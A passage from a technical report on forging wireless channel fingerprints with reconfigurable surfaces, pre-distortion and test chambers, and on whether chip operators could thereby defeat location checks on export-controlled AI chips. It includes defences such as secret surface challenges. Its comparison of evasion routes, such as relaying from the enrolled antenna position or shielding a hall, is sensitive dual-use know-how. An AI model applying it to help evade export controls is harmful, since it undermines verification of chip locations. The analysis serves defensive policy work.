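where $H_l$ is the channel from the transmitter to element $l$ and on to the receiver, and $r_l$ is +1 or −1, depending on the element's state. Once the surface is in place, the forger controls only these signs. The positions of the radios, the surface and everything else in the room determine each $H_l$.

To fake an event in a room where nothing is moving, the forger looks for a configuration whose contribution is close to what the real event would have added:

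$$H_{\text{meta}}(c) \approx H_{\text{event}}$$

Pre-distortion can cancel the real channel completely, but a surface leaves the existing paths in place and adds new ones.

### An example with four elements

Suppose the static channel is 1 at frequency A, and the forger wants the surface to add 0.15 + 0.10j. The surface has four elements, which contribute 0.10 + 0.02j, 0.03 + 0.09j, 0.06 − 0.05j and 0.02 − 0.03j in their +1 state.

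The receiver also measures a second frequency, B, where the forger wants to add 0.04 + 0.03j. The wavelength is different there, so the same elements contribute different amounts: −0.04 + 0.08j, 0.09 − 0.02j, 0.05 + 0.06j and 0.03 + 0.02j. The four signs apply at both frequencies. Three of the 16 possible configurations give these results:

| Signs of the elements | Added at A | Error at A | Added at B | Error at B |
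|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 0.21 + 0.03j | 0.092 | 0.13 + 0.14j | 0.142 |
| + + + − | 0.17 + 0.09j | 0.022 | 0.07 + 0.10j | 0.076 |
| + + − + | 0.09 + 0.13j | 0.067 | 0.03 + 0.02j | 0.014 |

Switching the fourth element brings the sum at A close to its target, and no other configuration comes closer, but it leaves the sum at B far from its target. A forger who wants the smallest total squared error would choose the last row, where the error at A is three times the smallest possible. A surface with 256 elements can get much closer because it has about $10^{77}$ configurations, though that is too many to try.

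Kortz and colleagues express the error as the squared difference between the forged and target channels, divided by the energy of the target channel. For the second row at frequency A, this is about 0.04%, or −34 dB. If the forger did nothing, the error would still be only 2.4%, or −16 dB, because the static paths make up most of the channel and already match the target. A figure in decibels is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much of the channel the forger had to change.

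### The physical deepfakes experiment

In a study published in November 2026, Kortz and colleagues attacked wireless sensing, in which software infers movement or breathing from changes in the channel. Earlier attacks with surfaces had imitated one feature that such software looks for. The new attack reproduces the channel itself, and therefore every feature calculated from it. The forger creates a "physical deepfake" by manipulating the surroundings so that a measurement matches the recording of a real event. Kortz and colleagues compare this to replaying a recorded message, but with a channel instead of a message.

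In the paper's model, the forger can enter the room, inspect the equipment, install a surface and listen to radio traffic. The forger can't read the victim's channel measurements and doesn't know how the victim's software works.

The main laboratory set-up had four transmitting and four receiving antennas, forming 16 links. An instrument measured each link at 129 frequencies across a 160 MHz band centred on 5.57 GHz, so each snapshot contained 2,064 complex coefficients. The two groups of antennas were 1 to 1.5 metres apart, and the surface was 20 centimetres from the transmitting group.

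The formula for $H_{\text{meta}}$ isn't enough to carry out the attack, because a forger can't measure each $H_l$ separately and the formula leaves out interactions between neighbouring elements. The researchers therefore trained a neural network, which they call a forward surrogate, to predict the channel that any configuration would produce. They trained it on measured channels for known configurations. One part of the network adds up the elements' contributions as in the formula, and another part learns how neighbouring elements interact.

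For each snapshot, a search program then looked for the configuration whose predicted channel was closest to the recorded one. It could choose configurations that nobody had measured. The search took about 3.5 seconds per snapshot on a single Nvidia H100, a processor that a chip operator may well own, and a forger can run all the searches in advance.

The researchers recorded the radio channel while a person walked, clapped and sat down, and then used the surface to reproduce the recordings. When they matched only one link at one frequency, the forged channel followed the recording closely in amplitude and phase. The error was between −37.3 and −36.3 dB, or about 0.02% of the channel's energy. Repeated measurements of an unchanged channel differed by about 0.008%, so the forgery was close to the limit of what the instrument could distinguish.

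### What makes a channel hard to match

The error grows with the number of coefficients one configuration must match. For one snapshot of the clapping recording, it was −34.1 dB across the 160 MHz band on a single link and −35.2 dB across all 16 links at a single frequency. When the researchers tried to match all 16 links across the whole band, it rose to −26.7 dB, or about 0.2%. The result still showed the rough pattern of clapping but did not meet their criterion for success, which required the error to be within the range of 99% of repeated measurements.

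The result for 16 links is relevant to catching a forger with a second receiver. Pre-distortion from one transmitting antenna can match only one receiving antenna at each frequency, whereas 256 signs give a surface more freedom. However, the receiving antennas in this test were grouped together, and the researchers did not test anchors spread around a building.

Noise in the verifier's measurements also helps the attacker. Kortz and colleagues added artificial noise to their measurements and widened the tolerance to match, since a noisy receiver can't reject small differences without also rejecting genuine measurements. As the noise grew, the attack's success rate approached 100%. With more links and wider bands, the attack needed more noise to succeed.

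Measuring more coefficients lets the verifier detect smaller errors, because independent noise averages out. The five-frequency test described earlier had an even chance of catching a forgery with an error of about 0.3%, so one with an error of 0.2% would pass more often than not. With 2,064 coefficients and the same noise, the error that gives an even chance falls to about 0.01%, and the 0.2% forgery would almost certainly fail. This advantage largely disappears if the verifier has to raise the threshold to allow for a moved rack, since changes in the room don't average out.

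The surface's size and position determine how much it can change the channel. In *The Battle of Metasurfaces*, Staat, Paar and Kumar (2025) tested this in an office with two identical surfaces, one strengthening the signal between two antennas and the other weakening it. The surface with more working elements generally won, and its margin grew as it gained elements. In another test, the weakening surface stayed 30 centimetres from one antenna while the researchers moved the strengthening surface away from the other. The strengthening surface won only when it was less than half a metre from its antenna.

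A wave reflected by the surface weakens on the way there and again on the way to the receiver. In open space, the amplitude each element contributes is inversely proportional to the product of the two distances. If a forger moved the surface from 20 centimetres to 2 metres from the transmitter and the distance to the receiver stayed about the same, each element would contribute a tenth as much. The forger would need about ten times as many elements to compensate, on a panel of nearly a square metre. The surface also has to face the antennas. When Staat and colleagues turned one by more than about 30 degrees, it lost its advantage. Its influence also varied strongly with frequency because of reflections in the room.

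Learning the channel can be the hardest part for the forger. Training the surrogate from scratch took about 30,000 measurements, or a little over an hour at the laboratory's speed of 0.13 seconds each. After the researchers moved the receiving antennas slightly, they could update the trained surrogate with fewer than 1,000 new measurements, which would take about two minutes. A larger rearrangement needed more measurements, but still fewer than training from scratch.

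### Five ways to learn the channel

Kortz and colleagues tested forgers with different access to the channel, from one who can measure it directly to one who knows nothing about the victim's equipment:

| Setting | How the forger learns what the surface does | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest partner | Controls the transmitter and measures the same channel in the opposite direction | Errors of −34 to −37 dB when matching one link or one frequency |
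| Feedback eavesdropper | Overhears unencrypted channel reports | Deceived three breathing monitors |
| Physical replica | Rebuilds the equipment in another room | Classifier recognised 34% of forged activities as intended |
| Symmetric proxy | Places an antenna at the mirror image of the victim's | Classifier recognised 58% of forged activities as intended |
| Environment cloning | Measures an object's reflections on one visit and copies them elsewhere | Errors of −15 to −19 dB for three objects |

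The laboratory experiments described so far belong to the dishonest-partner setting. This setting also most closely resembles a chip operator's position, because the operator has the radio module.

The breathing test used ordinary Wi-Fi equipment. Wi-Fi devices send each other compressed reports of the channel so that they can aim their signals, and the standard leaves these reports unencrypted. The forger recorded the reports while a person breathed ten times a minute and later used the surface to reproduce them. The surface changed the channel that a legitimate device measured, so the device's own reports contained the false result and the forger didn't need to tamper with them.

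Three published methods for estimating breathing rate gave 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute for the forgery, compared with 10.5, 10.0 and 10.2 for the genuine recording. The forger hadn't designed the attack for any of them. This supports the claim that copying the channel defeats software the forger has never seen, though breathing at one steady rate is a simple pattern to copy.

The activity test was harder because the forger could no longer observe the victim's channel. It used a single Wi-Fi link with a 20 MHz band, instead of the 160 MHz used in the laboratory set-up. A classifier trained to recognise clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving correctly identified 92.0% of genuine recordings, compared with 20% for random guessing.

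In the symmetric-proxy setting, the forger used an antenna in the same room to record the activities and measure the surface's effect. The forger then swapped left and right in the surface's reflections to aim them at the victim's antenna. The classifier assigned 58.0% of these forgeries to the intended activity. Shuffling the forged snapshots in time lowered this to 19.3%, so the classifier had responded to the pattern of movement.

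The physical replica achieved only 34.0%. Its response to the same surface configurations had a correlation of 0.73 with that of the victim's set-up, compared with 0.96 for repeated measurements of the victim's set-up. Even the forger's genuine recordings in the replica reached only 46.7%, because they were of different performances in a different room, so the surface wasn't the main cause of the poor result.

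Both figures varied considerably between test rounds, with standard deviations of 9.6 and 13.4 percentage points. The classifier labeled many of the failed forgeries as clapping or walking, whatever activity the forger intended. Small errors that changed from packet to packet added noise across the spectrum, which masked the signals of slower activities such as sitting down.

A location check that compares channels would be stricter than a classifier that only chooses among five activities. The average error across the band was −14.7 dB with the replica and −14.5 dB with the proxy, or about 3.5%. An error of that size would fail the original five-frequency test but pass the version whose threshold allows for a new rack.

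In the cloning test, the surface took the place of an object. The researchers measured the reflections from two cardboard sheets, one with an X and one with a Y in metallic tape, and from an irregular metal object. They found configurations that imitated each one at seven neighbouring antennas at once. Each imitation was at least 3.9 dB closer to the object it copied than any other object was. It also stayed closer when they moved it in half-centimetre steps to 89 positions without changing the configuration. This forger didn't need to know where the receiver was.

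### Events, not locations

Kortz and colleagues forged sensed events, but they never tried to forge a chip's location, which would mean making a radio in one place look like a radio in another.

When a forger fakes a person walking through an empty room, $H_{\text{static}}$ is the same in the forged channel as it would be in the genuine one. The surface supplies only the part that the person would have added. Two different places have different static channels, so to imitate another place, the surface would have to make up the difference between them:

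$$H_{\text{meta}}(c) \approx H_{\text{static}}^{\text{target}} - H_{\text{static}}^{\text{actual}}$$

This difference can be as large as the channel itself. The cloning test came closest to this problem because it copied a fixed reflection, but the transmitting antenna pointed straight at the object, and the surface replaced only that object. On the other hand, copying a fixed channel fingerprint would require only one surface configuration, whereas copying a moving person requires a new one for every snapshot.

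In the study, the room also had to stay the same between the time the forger learned the channel and the attack, or the configurations became outdated. A forger who can still observe the channel can update them, but one who relies on a replica can't tell that anything has changed. The forger also needs a recording of the event being forged. All the forged events in the study took place away from the direct line between the two antennas, where a person reflects the signal without blocking it.

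Learning the channel can also expose the forger, because trying thousands of configurations disturbs the channel. Kortz and colleagues argue that the disturbance would resemble noise and that a forger could make the changes gradually. They don't report testing whether a victim would notice.

### Earlier attacks and the traces they left

*RISiren* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a surface to make Wi-Fi sensing detect activities that weren't happening. The surface switches between two configurations, one that strengthens the signal and one that weakens it. The timing of the switches imitates the Doppler shifts (small changes in frequency) that a moving body causes.

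Staat and colleagues rebuilt the attack with a Wi-Fi transmitter and a Raspberry Pi as the receiver. The attack produced Doppler patterns that closely resembled those of a person walking and standing up, though nobody was moving in the room. But the channel jumped between two values, whereas a real person changes it smoothly. They noted that a receiver could detect these jumps, and they used a second surface to cancel the attack. Kortz and colleagues compared RISiren's method with their own and found the same weakness. The Doppler pattern looked right, but the raw channel showed a rectangular pattern that doesn't occur naturally.

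In *RIStealth*, Zhou, Li and colleagues attacked Wi-Fi systems that detect intruders. According to Chen and colleagues, the surface reflects signals away from the sensors, so it hides a real event rather than faking one. Zhou and colleagues say that interference from a surface behaves like natural reflections and is therefore harder to detect than interference from an active radio. That may be enough to hide an intruder, but a natural-looking reflection can still fail to match an enrolled fingerprint.

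*Sensing Safety Analysis for Vehicular Networks with Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)* (Shui, Saad and Chen, 2025) studies a surface that deceives a combined radar and communication system, but only in simulation. A roadside station sends a 28 GHz signal towards a car and measures the echo. The echo's delay gives the car's distance, its Doppler shift gives the speed, and the station's antennas measure the angle. A surface beside the road returns a second echo and steadily advances its phase, which the station measures as a change in frequency.

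The simulated car moved at 10 metres per second. When the station's beam pointed towards the surface, the surface could make the car appear to move at anything from 0.1 to 14.9 metres per second. When the beam missed the car by 5 degrees, the error in the estimated angle could reach 65 degrees. The attack didn't work when the beam pointed directly at the car.

The paper's abstract also lists the echo's delay among the quantities the surface spoofs, but the analysis assumes that the station measures this delay correctly. The surface has to delay its false echo so that it arrives with the car's real one, or the station could separate the two by their arrival times. An ordinary surface can't do this, so Shui and colleagues assumed a special design that stores the signal briefly before reflecting it.

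In a follow-up simulation, *Analysis and Detection of RIS-based Spoofing in Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)*, Shui, Chou and colleagues (2025) tried to make the false readings plausible over a whole journey. A sudden jump in speed or position would be easy to notice, so the attacker chose false values that changed at a realistic rate. The defender used a detector that had learned rules that real journeys follow. It was right about only 74.17% of journeys, though this was much better than the method they compared it with. A stationary chip has no speed or route to check, so the false angles are the most relevant result for location checks, but neither study measured them with a real surface.

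### What a surface cannot do

A surface can counteract an existing path at a particular antenna by adding a strong enough wave of opposite phase, but the path itself remains. In one test by Staat and colleagues, a surface reduced the signal between two antennas by about 10 dB, which left a tenth of the power. In the four-element example, however, the elements can contribute at most 0.31 in total at frequency A, even if all their waves arrive in step. The surface alone could therefore never cancel static paths that add up to 1, though a forger could also weaken those paths by other means, such as absorbing panels.

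Each surface also works only over a limited band, because its elements must be sized for the wavelength. A verifier who measures outside the 5 GHz panel's band would see the real channel there, though a forger could install another surface designed for those frequencies. Kortz and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that several surfaces could also divide up the links or frequencies, which might reduce the errors they found when one panel had to match them all.

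Finally, a surface can't make a signal arrive earlier than the direct path allows, because the route via the surface is at least as long as the straight line between the two radios. If the radios are 10 metres apart and the surface is 6 metres from one and 5 metres from the other, the reflected copy travels 11 metres and arrives about 3 nanoseconds after the direct one. A special surface like the one in the vehicle simulations can only add to this delay, so Shui and colleagues required their surface to be no farther from the station than the car was. With a maximum added delay of 0.32 microseconds, the surface could match cars up to 48 metres beyond itself.

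The verifier can use this limit only if its measurement can separate the arrivals. The shortest delay a receiver can resolve is roughly one divided by the bandwidth. For a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel this is 50 nanoseconds, during which a signal travels 15 metres, so the direct copy and the surface's copy usually merge. At 160 MHz it is about 6 nanoseconds, or 1.9 metres. In the laboratory set-up, the surface was 20 centimetres from the transmitters and added a detour of at most about 40 centimetres, which is too short to resolve even at 160 MHz.

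## Could a chip operator forge the fingerprint of an approved site?

No one appears to have published a test of forging a channel fingerprint to defeat a location check on an AI chip. Research on locating chips has focused on timing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), for example, describes how manufacturers could add a delay-based check with a firmware update. Research on forging channels has used small radios, Wi-Fi equipment and laboratory instruments. Conclusions about data halls are therefore inferred from those results, and an experiment in a real hall could prove some of them wrong.

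### The operator compared with a laboratory forger

The forger in the physical deepfakes study was only a visitor to the victim's room, but a chip operator owns the room and can also shield it. Shielding is probably the operator's most useful extra power, because absorbing panels can weaken many of the existing signal paths, which a surface can't remove.

Suppose that at some frequency the existing paths add up to 1 and a surface can add at most 0.3. The fingerprint of another place has about the same strength but unrelated phases, so the surface typically has to make up a difference of about 1.4, far more than it can add. Now suppose that panels reduce the existing paths to 0.1 without blocking the surface, and the operator raises the transmit power by 14 dB. The existing paths then contribute 0.5 and the surface up to 1.5, enough to produce any target of strength 1 at that frequency. Nobody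 has measured this in a hall, and matching many frequencies and anchors at once would be harder. But the survey by Chen and colleagues describes a related everyday use, in which a surface 2 metres from a transmitter restores a link after an obstacle blocks the direct path.

If the anchors transmit, the operator can also measure the channel from the chip's end for months. The laboratory forger needed only about an hour of measurements.

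But the operator's task is larger. Kortz and colleagues say their forger only needed to change the channel about as much as a person's reflections would. Their antennas were also close together, whereas a verifier could spread its anchors around a hall so that no single panel is close to all of them.

Measuring at random times may not help the verifier much, because the fingerprint of a place is fixed and the operator could leave one forgery running day and night. Random checks are more useful against an operator who brings chips back to the approved site for scheduled inspections, or whose forgery goes out of date when someone moves a rack.

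The number of chips probably matters more. Each chip has a different fingerprint at each anchor, but a surface can hold only one configuration at a time. If the verifier checks a thousand chips in an unpredictable order, the operator needs up to a thousand configurations and has to know which chip is answering. If two chips answered at once on different frequencies, the operator would need a single configuration that works for both.

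### Radio conditions in a data hall

The closest published measurements come from research on terahertz links between servers. These links use frequencies roughly 20 or more times that of 5 GHz Wi-Fi, so the results are only a rough guide to how a Wi-Fi or cellular check would perform.

*A Measurement-Calibrated AI-Assisted Digital Twin for Terahertz Wireless Data Centers* (2026) estimated coverage with a computer model fitted to measurements. A ceiling transmitter gave a usable signal at more than 95% of positions, compared with about 70% for a transmitter on one rack, because other racks and parts of the building blocked the rack transmitter's signal. Ceiling anchors would probably reach more chips at Wi-Fi frequencies too, but the difference may be smaller because longer waves bend around obstacles more easily.

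*Tri-Band Channel Measurement-Enabled Multi-Layer Digital Twin for Terahertz Wireless Data Centers* (2026) reports a delay spread of 0.39 nanoseconds. Delay spread measures how far apart in time the copies of a signal arrive. A signal travels about 12 centimetres in 0.39 nanoseconds.

The duration of the echoes affects how difficult a fingerprint is to forge. If they last for a time $T$ and the band has width $B$, a measurement between two antennas contains roughly

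$$N \approx 1 + BT$$

independent values, even if the receiver reports hundreds of frequencies. With echoes that die out within 2 nanoseconds, a 160 MHz measurement contains little more than one independent value, so a forger who matched one frequency would nearly match the whole band. With echoes that last 200 nanoseconds, it contains about 33.

Wi-Fi signals probably bounce around a hall full of metal racks for much longer than terahertz signals do. That would help the verifier, but a designer should measure the effect before relying on a wide band for security.

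### What phone test chambers can reproduce

Phone makers already recreate chosen radio environments around a device. In a multi-probe chamber, absorbers line the walls and several transmitting antennas, called probes, surround the device. A channel emulator delays and weakens copies of a signal and feeds them to the probes, so that the waves reaching the device resemble those in a street or an office.

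This equipment can be compact. *A Bandwidth Scalable Millimetre Wave Over-The-Air Test System with Low Complexity* (2020) describes two chambers, each about 113 by 73 by 48 centimetres. One device transmits in the first chamber, an emulator applies the chosen channel to its signal, and the second chamber transmits the result to another device. Without an emulated channel, the chambers and converters behaved almost like a single clean path, and a simple correction of gain and delay made their response nearly equal across the band. The chambers themselves would therefore do little to distort a forged fingerprint.

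Reproducing a radio field throughout a larger space is harder. In one plane, an arbitrary field inside a circle of radius $r$ requires roughly

$$K \approx \frac{4\pi r}{\lambda} + 1$$

probes. For a circle 20 centimetres across, that is about 22 probes at 5 GHz and nearly 120 at 28 GHz. *Dynamic mmWave Channel Emulation in a Cost-Effective MPAC with Dominant-Cluster Concept* (2020) simplifies the problem by reproducing a dominant group of paths, and its simulations at 28 GHz used only one to ten probes.

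A location check records only the output of a few antennas, not the signal throughout a whole volume, so in principle a forger needs only about as many probes as there are antennas. *Flexible Multi-Target Angular Emulation for Over-the-Air Testing of Large-Scale ISAC Base Stations* (2026) uses a related approach to make a large base station detect several artificial radar targets. The testers first measure the response between every probe and every antenna, which they can do because they have access to each antenna's output. A chip operator has similar access to a radio module in its possession, but not to a sealed anchor that keeps its measurements secret.

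Success in phone testing also doesn't prove that a chamber can match an enrolled fingerprint. The standard tests specify the directions, delays, Doppler shifts and polarisation of groups of paths, and many different fingerprints fit the same specification. The result can be hard to verify too. According to *Recent Activities of a European Union Joint Research Project on Metrology* (2024), engineers usually calibrate millimetre-wave chambers with a vertically polarised antenna, and suitable horizontally polarised ones are scarce. They therefore can't confirm how the chamber mixes the two polarisations.

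The same project worked on reverberation chambers, metal rooms that add many echoes, as a data hall probably does. These echoes distort the emulated channel, but the project describes a two-step method of cancelling them as rather effective. This suggests that such echoes alone would not stop an operator from imposing a chosen channel, provided the operator can measure the room's effect and nothing moves.

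Bandwidth is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because 5G test equipment has to handle signals up to 100 MHz wide in the lower bands and 400 MHz wide at millimetre waves. Cost is harder to establish because manufacturers rarely publish prices. As a rough guess, a commercial emulator costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full multi-probe chamber costs more, though an operator who has to deceive only one or two antennas wouldn't need the full chamber. For comparison, *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork.

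### Anchors fixed at the approved site

Suppose the verifier attaches sealed anchors to the building and can tell if anyone opens or moves them. If the operator then sends the chip abroad, the operator needs another transmitter near the anchors to forge the fingerprint, because a passive surface can't replace a transmitter.

The operator's simplest option is to put that transmitter exactly where the chip's antenna was. Its channel is then nearly the same as the original radio's, so the operator doesn't need to forge a fingerprint. If the transmitter relays replies from the real chip, the signatures are also genuine. The fingerprint check would at most detect small differences in the antenna or its position.

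If the chip has only moved to another rack, its radio is still within range, and the operator could try to forge the old fingerprint with pre-distortion or a surface. This is the easiest case for the verifier to defend, because it can use widely spaced anchors that measure a wide band and never transmit. The operator then can't easily learn the channels or check whether the forgery works. But moving a chip between racks does little to evade export controls.

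A match with fixed anchors is therefore evidence that a radio is operating at the approved site, probably at or very near the enrolled position. Because the verifier knows where the anchors are, the match also indicates that the radio is in the country. Neither conclusion applies to the GPU unless the design binds the GPU to the radio and rules out a relay.

In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the GPU package. They warn that any other placement leaves a "stretchable link" between the radio and the chip's key. In their design, the operator controls the chip's surroundings and network, but a licensed carrier or other neutral company runs the base station at the site. The verifier compares the base station that the chip reports with the carrier's own records. An imitation base station abroad won't appear in those records, so the operator has to relay through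 the real one.

The researchers specified this comparison but haven't simulated it. They also leave open how a verifier could calibrate its timing threshold for each base station without interference from the chip's owner. A fingerprint check has the same problem when the approved site's fingerprint is first recorded.

### Anchors that can move with the chips

An anchor inside a server rack is close to the chip and easy to install, but the operator can ship the whole rack. The strongest reflections inside a metal cabinet probably come from the cabinet itself, so the fingerprint might still match at the new site without any forgery.

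*The Chip Security Act* (2026), by the American Security Fund (ASF), an advocacy group, and GeoComply, which specialises in location technology, cites a similar case. It quotes a report by The Information that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used chips that had passed inspection in data centres in unspecified countries and were then dismantled and shipped to China. The account is second-hand, and both organisations favour location checks. If it is right, whoever shipped the chips could have shipped movable anchors with them.

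Anchors could check their distances from one another, as ASF and GeoComply suggest for the servers in an internet timing scheme. This would expose an operator who moved a single anchor, but not an operator who moved them all and set them up in the same arrangement elsewhere. So at least one anchor needs a reliable link to something the operator can't move.

If the anchors are spread around the hall instead of inside the racks, the operator also has to reproduce the hall's reflections. The obvious method is to build a copy of the hall, but the replica in the deepfakes study produced only rough forgeries. Standard racks would make a data hall easier to copy, though small errors in position would still matter.

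Kortz and colleagues suggest that a ray-tracing simulation could replace the physical copy. In the terahertz measurements, calibrated ray tracing reproduced the three dominant groups of paths accurately but missed some scattered energy, so the predicted delay spread was 5.9% too low. Adding a model of the scattering brought the prediction to within 1% of the measured value. Matching the delay spread doesn't show that a simulation can predict a fingerprint, because very different fingerprints can have the same delay spread.

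An operator that can move the anchors may be able to forge the fingerprint without copying the hall. It could isolate the anchors and the chip's radio from their surroundings and put a channel emulator between them, as phone testers do. It would need to know the enrolled channels, which it might have been able to measure before the move.

If the anchors can be moved, a fingerprint match shows only that the chip's radio and the anchors are still operating together, or that someone has imitated the conditions between them. It doesn't confirm which hall or country the chip is in, or even that the chip has stayed in place.

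### No anchors

The cheapest scheme has no anchors, and the chip reports the cell towers, Wi-Fi routers or satellites whose signals it receives. The operator can then put the chip in a shielded hall abroad, which works much like a phone test chamber, and supply the approved site's signals inside it. If the chip reports only identities and signal strengths, the operator doesn't have to reproduce the radio channel in detail.

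Data halls make this easier because genuine signals are often missing anyway. Satellite signals often can't penetrate their walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. A verifier therefore can't treat missing satellite signals as evidence of shielding. The consistency check that Liu and Papadimitratos developed for phones assumes that several genuine access points or base stations are within range, which may not be true in a data hall even without tampering.

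Researchers have repeatedly fooled commercial systems that rely on outside signals. After the attack on Skyhook, other researchers used fake access points to fool the Wi-Fi positioning services of Google, Apple and Microsoft, according to *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (2024). In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on Automated Frequency Coordination System in Wi-Fi 6E* (2025), Dong, Yang and colleagues falsified the location that a commercial access point reports under US radio rules, even though its connection was encrypted and its firmware was locked.

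In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus describes a similar weakness in location checks that use internet timing. If a chip measures its delay to well-known public servers, a private data centre can imitate those servers. Best recommends authenticated connections, though authentication alone would not stop a relay.

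None of the four location claims, even the weak claim that the chip is not in a named country, is secure against an operator who can shield the hall. A suspicious report is still useful. If a chip that should be in Malaysia reports several Chinese cell towers, it is probably in China, because its operator has little reason to fake that result. This could catch careless smugglers. A report of Malaysian towers would be only weak evidence that the chip is in Malaysia, because a careful smuggler could fake it.

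### The operator's easiest route

Reconfigurable surfaces are rarely the easiest way to defeat these checks. The table compares the main routes. Its judgments about data halls are inferences.

| Route | What the operator must know about the channel | Where it could work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the radio module behind | Nothing | Fixed anchors, if the module and GPU are separable | Needs no forgery |
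| Relay through an antenna in the old position | Nothing, if the antenna and surroundings stay the same | Fixed anchors, if the check can't detect the delay | Follows from how fingerprints work, but untested on chips |
| Pre-distort the signal | The real and enrolled channels | Any transmitter within range of the anchors | 95% success with small laboratory radios and one receiver |
| Use a channel emulator or test chamber | The enrolled channel and the equipment's own response | Movable anchors or none | Phone makers synthesise environments, but usually not exact fingerprints |
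| Use a reconfigurable surface | The enrolled channel and the surface's effect on the real one | A radio still within range of the anchors | Forged events, but no forged locations |

Leaving the module behind costs almost nothing, but a relay costs more at scale because each chip has a different enrolled position. An operator who moved a thousand chips would need antennas in a thousand places, although fewer radios could switch between those antennas.

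A surface is most attractive to an operator who can't touch the radio or its antenna but can alter the room. It might also correct for a relay antenna that is slightly out of place. The remaining difference would be small, and surfaces have already produced small changes of this kind in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have tested a surface together with a relay.

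## Defences that the verifier controls

An operator who has learned a fixed fingerprint can reuse the same forgery for as long as the fingerprint stays valid. To prevent this, the verifier can secretly change the radio environment before each check and test whether the measurement changes as predicted. The change is a physical challenge that serves the same purpose as the fresh random number in attestation. A reconfigurable surface is a convenient way to create such a challenge. The studies below deal with mobile networks, Wi-Fi and a desktop computer, and none tested a location check on AI chips.

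### A challenge made of reflections

*Analysis of Challenge-Response Authentication With Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces* (Tomasin, Elwakeel and colleagues, 2024) studies a base station that authenticates a phone. In a chip check, an anchor would replace the base station and the chip's radio module would replace the phone. The verifier controls a reconfigurable intelligent surface over a secure cable. An obstacle blocks the direct path, so the module's signal reaches the anchor only via the surface.

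1. At enrolment, the module transmits known training signals while the surface steps through a set of configurations. Cryptography confirms that the signals come from the right module. From these measurements the anchor can calculate the channel that any other configuration would produce.
2. Before each check, the verifier picks a random configuration $c$ and keeps it secret. This is the challenge.
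3. The module transmits, and the anchor estimates the channel $\hat q$ from what it receives. This is the response.
4. The anchor calculates the channel $q(c)$ that it expects and compares the two:

$$\Psi = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\sum_m\left|\hat q_m - q_m(c)\right|^2$$

Here $m$ numbers the pairs of transmitting and receiving antennas, and $\sigma^2$ is the combined noise power of the measurement and the prediction.

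5. If $\Psi$ is below a threshold, the anchor accepts the message. The verifier then chooses a new configuration for the next one.

This is nearly the same test as for a fixed fingerprint, but the reference changes every time. In the earlier example with four elements, switching the third element changed the surface's contribution at frequency A from 0.21 + 0.03j to 0.09 + 0.13j. If the signal has no other path and an operator replays the first channel when the verifier expects the second, the error has about as much energy as the expected signal.

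### Where the secret helps

Tomasin and colleagues assumed an attacker with unlimited power, at least as many antennas as the base station, and knowledge of the training signal. In the worst case, the attacker also knows every channel, but it never knows the surface's current configuration. If it transmits straight to the base station, it can use pre-distortion to produce any channel, but it has to guess which one to produce. An attacker who knows all the channels does best to imitate their average over the possible configurations. This average is zero when the surface's phases are completely random, so knowing the channels then gives no advantage.

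Random phases also weaken the link, because a surface normally directs the signal towards the receiver. The researchers therefore let each phase vary only within a limited range around its best value and simulated the effect of widening that range. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and an attacker who knew the channels fairly well, the share of missed attacks fell from about 10% with a fixed surface to about 0.1% with completely random phases. Complete randomness lowered the data rate by about 20%, but a range that lowered it by only 1% still reduced missed attacks considerably. A location check sends little data, so it can tolerate the 20% loss.

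The figure of 0.1% seems to require a much cleaner signal than the paper specifies. For one antenna at each end, many elements and completely random phases, its formula for the probability of missing an attack simplifies to

$$P_{\text{miss}} = 1 - \alpha^{1/(1+S/2)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $S$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The stated noise level makes $S$ equal to 100, which gives 13%. Reaching 0.1% would take a ratio of about 14,000. A verifier with an ordinary signal can repeat the challenge instead. If the module must pass three checks with fresh configurations, an attacker who passes each with a probability of 13% passes all three about 0.2% of the time. An honest module then fails at least one check about 0.3% of the time.

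### Where the secret doesn't help

The protection disappears if the attacker transmits via the surface, because the surface then applies the secret configuration to the attacker's signal too, so the attacker doesn't have to guess it. Tomasin and colleagues found that an attacker who does this and knows all the channels passes as often as the honest device. An attacker with partial knowledge passes less often, but the check is still only as secure as one with a fixed fingerprint.

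A chip operator controls the hall, so it can easily put a relay antenna in the module's old position. Because the surface changes the relay's channel exactly as it would have changed the module's, a secret surface configuration does not help expose a relay at the enrolled position. The secret configuration does defeat recordings, permanently forged channels and any channel emulator that bypasses the surface.

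The operator may also be able to discover the configuration by placing receivers around the hall and measuring how the surface changes their channels. A panel of 64 two-state elements has only 64 unknown signs, and an operator who knows what each element contributes could in principle work them out from measurements at enough frequencies and antennas. The verifier can limit the time available by changing the configuration just before the module transmits. The forger in the physical deepfakes study needed seconds to find each configuration for its own surface, far longer than a Wi-Fi preamble lasts. But a transmitter that pre-distorts its signal needs a much simpler calculation, and nobody appears to have tested how fast an operator could do it.

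### Multiple paths as a defence

A surface may make a forgery harder even if the attacker knows its configuration. *Security Analysis of RIS-Assisted Physical-Layer Authentication Over Multipath Channels* (Senigagliesi, Guglielmi and colleagues, July 2026) analyses an attacker who knows every channel and whose signal reaches the receiver only through the surface. The surface stays in the configuration that is best for communication, so the attacker faces no secret challenge.

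With a single antenna, the attacker can only multiply its signal by one complex number $q$, which changes its strength and phase. If $\mathbf{c}_A$ is the honest device's channel to the receiver's antennas and $\mathbf{c}_T$ is the attacker's, the best choice of $q$ minimises

$$\zeta = \lVert q\,\mathbf{c}_T - \mathbf{c}_A\rVert^2$$

Suppose the receiver has two antennas and expects the channel (1, 0.5). An attacker whose channel is (0.4, 0.2) can multiply its signal by 2.5 and match it exactly. An attacker whose channel is (0.2, 0.4) gets closest by doubling its signal, which gives (0.4, 0.8) and leaves an error with 36% of the energy of the expected channel.

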